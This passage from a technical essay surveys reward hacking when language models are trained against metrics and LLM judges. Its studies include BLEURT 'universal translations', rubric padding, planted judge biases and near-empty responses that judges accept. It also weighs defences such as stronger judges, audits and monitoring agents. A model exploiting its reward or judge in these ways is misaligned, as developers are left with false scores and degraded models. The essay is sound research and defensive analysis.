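| Run | Number of runs | Good run? | Advantage, wording judge | Advantage, records judge |
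|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Yes | +0.77 | +0.58 |
| B | 3 | Yes | −1.29 | +0.58 |
| C | 2 | No | +0.77 | −1.73 |

With the wording judge, training suppresses B, a valid route, and strengthens C, the bad run, as much as A, the other valid route. If B disappears while A and C keep their ratio of three to two, the judge's pass rate rises from 62.5% to 100%, but the share of good runs falls from 75% to 60%. More training won't correct this, because every advantage is zero once the judge passes all eight runs. Uniform errors with a positive J would only have slowed learning, but these errors change what the policy learns.

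How much an accepted run gains depends on the share q of its group that the judge accepts:

advantage of an accepted run = √[(1 − q) ÷ q]

An accepted run gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but 0.38 if the judge accepts seven. A false acceptance therefore has the most influence on hard items, where the policy rarely produces anything else that the judge accepts.

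### When metrics become training targets

Researchers encountered this problem long before LLM judges. In 2017, Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a summariser with ROUGE as the reward. It scored about 41 on ROUGE-1, while a model trained only to imitate human summaries scored 38. But people rated its readability at 4.2 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the imitation model. A model trained on both objectives scored about 40 on ROUGE-1 and had the best readability, 7.0.

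Training can exploit neural metrics as well. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, fine-tuned translation models on one metric at a time. For each sentence, the model wrote 12 candidates, the metric compared them with the human reference, and training shifted probability towards the better ones to lower this quantity:

expected risk = sum over candidates of (probability of the candidate × its loss according to the metric)

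In English-to-German translation, training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. For more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced one of two almost identical German hotel reviews, regardless of the source. Yan and colleagues call these "universal translations" because BLEURT scores them highly against any reference. One scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." A correct human reference does little to prevent this if the metric can give high scores to text unrelated to the reference.

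The English–German training data contain many hotel reviews, which probably made such sentences easy for the model to produce. The failure also depended on the target language and how long training lasted. In translation into English, other neural metrics rose along with BLEURT. In translation into German, they also rose at first, so a short trial could have missed the collapse.

Training on COMET raised COMET scores by 13% and lowered BLEU scores by 15%. Without human ratings, we can't tell whether the translations got worse or only moved away from the reference's wording.

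A system's BLEU score can fall because its translations improve. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) built two English-to-German systems from the same components. At each development decision, such as whether to combine several models, they chose the option with the higher BLEU score on an earlier test set. They calculated BLEU using mainly standard references for one system, and paraphrased references for the other. The table shows the results on a new test set.

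| Measure | Chosen with standard references | Chosen with paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, standard references | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Human rating of quality (maximum 6) | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

A developer who trusted standard BLEU would have rejected the better system. The two systems differed partly in whether they combined four models. Combining them raised BLEU from 41.1 to 43.6 with standard references but lowered it from 13.6 to 13.3 with paraphrased ones. Freitag and colleagues suspect that combining models favours common, average wording. A few design decisions were enough to make BLEU disagree with human judgment, even though nobody trained these systems on BLEU directly.

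A translation system in a contest can write many candidates and keep the one that a metric scores highest. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that their automatic rankings might favour systems that do this. Some teams had used one of the ranking's LLM judges as a reward model.

In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri, where the organisers used only chrF and it came 21st of 35. But people rated it considerably lower than the best systems, which gave the organisers reason to worry. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the human evaluation, winning in 14 pairs.

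The system may be weak in Bhojpuri, and the rankings alone don't prove that its developers tuned it on the metrics. But the result shows that combining metrics isn't a reliable safeguard, since most of these rankings averaged five metrics, two of which used the human reference.

### LLM judges with lists of criteria

An LLM judge with a list of criteria can give credit for points that an answer doesn't cover. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how this error changes during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge credited. The criteria were model-written, so the results bear only indirectly on human references.

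They compared two training judges, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same criteria but did not influence training. They call the panel's score the "reference reward", although it involves no human reference.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues counted the criteria that the training judge had newly credited but all three panel members rejected.

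| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Rejected new credits, medicine | Rejected new credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% to 83% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15% to 21%, no rise | 19% to 28%, no rise |

The panel makes mistakes too, although it matched human graders about as well as people match each other. A separate test on HealthBench, for which physicians wrote the criteria, supports the result. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 at the end of training and was still improving.

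In 36% of the wrong credits, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. The wording judge makes the same kind of mistake with run C. The mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both training judges, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other.

Correct verdicts can also mislead training if the criteria are incomplete. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

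The criteria may explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Longer answers can earn more of this credit, and the trained model's answers became longer and included more false claims.

People might be less critical of the trained model than the panel was, because judges without criteria have their own biases and the largest loss was for length. HealthBench doesn't settle the question, because 76% of its weight also rewards content that is present. Many annotations for agents have the same gap, as in the example of Priya's PDF.

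### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of the judge's biases or when the policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known bias to the reward:

reward = score from a judge without the added bias + 0.5 if the answer has the planted feature

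The planted features were stylistic traits, such as self-praise, that don't make an answer better. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks, testing four features on each set, one at a time. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478.

The damage was clearest on instruction following. The model scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a planted bias, but only 23.7 to 27.3 in the three runs where it exploited one. On HealthBench, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 to 44.4 in the runs with exploitation. Scores on Arena-Hard, a more general benchmark, hardly changed in some of these runs, possibly because its LLM judge rewards the same features.

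The policy generally found a feature sooner if good answers tended to have it. In the two slowest cases, the odds of having the feature were about half as high for good answers as for bad ones, and exploitation began after step 450. In the three fastest, the odds were about equal and exploitation began by step 116. If this holds for human references, a policy should quickly learn to imitate optional features that good answers often share with the reference, such as its format. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and the pattern comes from a small sample of six runs.

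### A task with an exact answer

These studies used LLMs to decide the right verdict. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute it. A set of access rules allows or blocks an agent's tool call based on ten features, such as the tool, the target and the user's role. The policy has to explain a decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can work out exactly which features were enough to determine each decision.

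The true score combines the share of named features that mattered and the share of necessary features that the policy named. It is reduced for excessive length or the wrong decision. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model, which started at 0.731, for 150 steps with various judges. Before training, they tested how often each judge preferred the worse of two explanations. The table shows one run for each judge.

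| What the training judge checks | Prefers the worse explanation | Judge's score at the end of training | True score on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0% | 0.93 | 0.838 |
| Exact score, but with an LLM identifying the named features | 9% | 1.00 | 0.865 |
| Only that the necessary features are named | 13% | 1.00 | 0.692 |
| Only that the named features are enough for the decision | 21% | 1.00 | 0.667 |
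| Only the decision | 50% | 1.00 | 0.714 |

We can't tell from the judges' scores which training worked. Four judges were giving perfect scores by the end of training, but the model improved with only one of them. On new items, the judge that checked whether the named features were enough gave a score of 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. The policy had learned to name seven or eight features, because a list that includes nearly everything almost always contains enough. The judge that checked only the decision soon passed every answer, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

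A judge whose copy of the rules was missing one rule did little harm. In two runs the model reached 0.875 and 0.840, about the same as the 0.838 and 0.905 it reached with the exact score. This judge often gave the wrong score but usually still scored the better explanation higher, which is mostly what GRPO depends on. A slightly outdated reference might be harmless for the same reason, unless judging the item depends on the outdated part.

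The direction of these results is more certain than their size. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, training on whether the named features were enough was always worse than training on the exact score, and significantly worse in seven runs. But the loss was only 0.02 to 0.10 points, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why it was smaller. The good result with an LLM comes from a single run.

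### Accepting answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many judges accepted responses that contained no answer, even with the correct answer available for comparison. In some cases they did so up to 80% of the time. The researchers discovered this when a policy collapsed during training. It had started to write responses of fewer than 30 tokens that didn't solve the task, and the judge kept rewarding them.

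Larger judges weren't necessarily safer. On a set of general reasoning questions, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted one worthless response 68% of the time, while the 7-billion version accepted it 20% of the time. Newer judges differ widely. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that the 2026 model Qwen3.6 35B accepted one worthless response to 85% of mathematics problems, while Qwen3.8 27B accepted each of the 14 worthless responses tested at most 1.5% of the time.

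A judge's flaw matters in training only if the policy produces responses that trigger it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a measure called *exposure*:

exposure = responses per training step × share with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of responses per training step that contain it and are rewarded by the judge. If 1% of 256 responses have a pattern and the judge accepts 80% of them, the exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.80, or about two. The researchers calculated each pattern's exposure before training a small model on mathematics. The model exploited a pattern in 12 of their 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often took over first in only 6 of those 12 runs.

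Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to these problems early in training, so each accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy problems.

These runs don't show how often such exploits would arise naturally. The original model produced the patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers first trained it on examples that contained them. Three comparison runs without those examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

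Ordinary mistakes may be a greater risk for judges with references. In the cancellation example, a quarter of the policy's first runs are already of type C and the judge accepts them all, so training rewards them far more often than a response the policy almost never writes. Lyu and colleagues did not test such cases.

### How well do the defences work?

The table lists the clearest measurements of four defences. They use different outcomes, so their sizes aren't comparable.

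| Defence | Outcome | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | New credits that the panel rejected late in medical training | 65% | About 20% |
| Retraining the judge on failures (Zhao and colleagues) | Acceptance of one worthless response | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| Adding BERTScore to BLEURT (Yan and colleagues) | Variety of the translations, in bits | 6.58 | 11.55 |
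| Rejecting one known exploit by rule (Lyu and colleagues) | Start of the first exploitation | – | 10 to 20 steps later |

Using a stronger judge is the remedy best supported by actual training runs, since it also roughly halved the decline in overall quality that the panel found without criteria. But higher accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee better resistance to exploitation. When Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges on hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge (97.9%) in all three runs and the less accurate one (93.3%) in only one. A stronger judge also can't supply missing criteria.

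Zhao and colleagues retrained their judge on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 responses with no real solution, labelled as wrong. The new judge rejected nearly all the worthless responses they tested, none of which was in the training data, and still agreed closely with people on normal answers (a kappa of 0.90). This is an easy way to repair a known kind of failure, but the test used a fixed list of ten responses, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploit that had taken over in two earlier runs, a different one took over.

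Yan and colleagues' second metric completely prevented the collapse. Variety reached 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, which means that all the translations were different. Mixing in ordinary training on the human translations also kept the other metrics stable, much like the mixed objective for summaries. But two metrics can share a flaw, and no one rated these translations, so we only know that the obvious failure disappeared.

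A better-designed reward can also remove the incentive. In Arunkumar and colleagues' task, the exact score penalises unnecessary features, and the policy learned to name fewer of them. For agents, the equivalent is an annotation that also forbids unrequested changes, with a line such as "March order untouched".

Stopping early limits the damage if developers know when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini, the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, long after the panel's score had peaked. The researchers found a warning sign by having the policy write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measuring how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the criteria. When this gap stopped shrinking, the policy had stopped learning what the criteria required. The gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak in all four main runs.

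Training logs can also help. Wang and colleagues gave an LLM agent the policy's answers and rewards without revealing the planted bias. The agent located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average across the six runs where it occurred, while simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed it entirely in three runs. The agent succeeded because the planted features were visible in the text. It would probably have more trouble with a confident wrong answer that looks like a correct one, and this comparison doesn't measure how often it raises false alarms.

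Human audits can catch errors that leave no such trace, if the auditors check the facts or the order records themselves. If a share w of accepted runs is bad, an audit of n random accepted runs finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

In the cancellation example, two of the five accepted runs are bad. At that rate, an audit of six accepted runs would have a 95% chance of including a bad one. If only 5% were bad, the audit would need 59 runs for the same chance.

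Auditors should also check rejected runs, starting before training. In the example, all the runs rejected at that point are good ones of type B. After training, the policy no longer produces B, so an audit would find no false rejections and the judge would look better than it is. Later audits need new samples because the errors change, as they did in medicine, where a growing share of the new credits were wrong.

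There is little direct evidence on how much such audits improve training, apart from the simulations and language-model test by Moya and colleagues. The studies of criteria used people mainly to check the judges and detectors and did not feed new human verdicts back into the reward during training.

Developers can also keep some references out of training and use them only for testing, but new references in the same style may share the old bias. In the translation experiment by Freitag and colleagues, both sets of test references were new. Scores based on the standard references still put the worse system ahead by 5.2 points, and only scores based on the paraphrased ones matched human judgments. A held-out reference should therefore come from a different writer and, if possible, describe success differently.

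For the cancellation item, a second annotator could record the required end state while the reward still uses the first annotation. The share of runs matching the second annotation would then fall as the reward rose. None of these studies has tried this with human annotations for agents.
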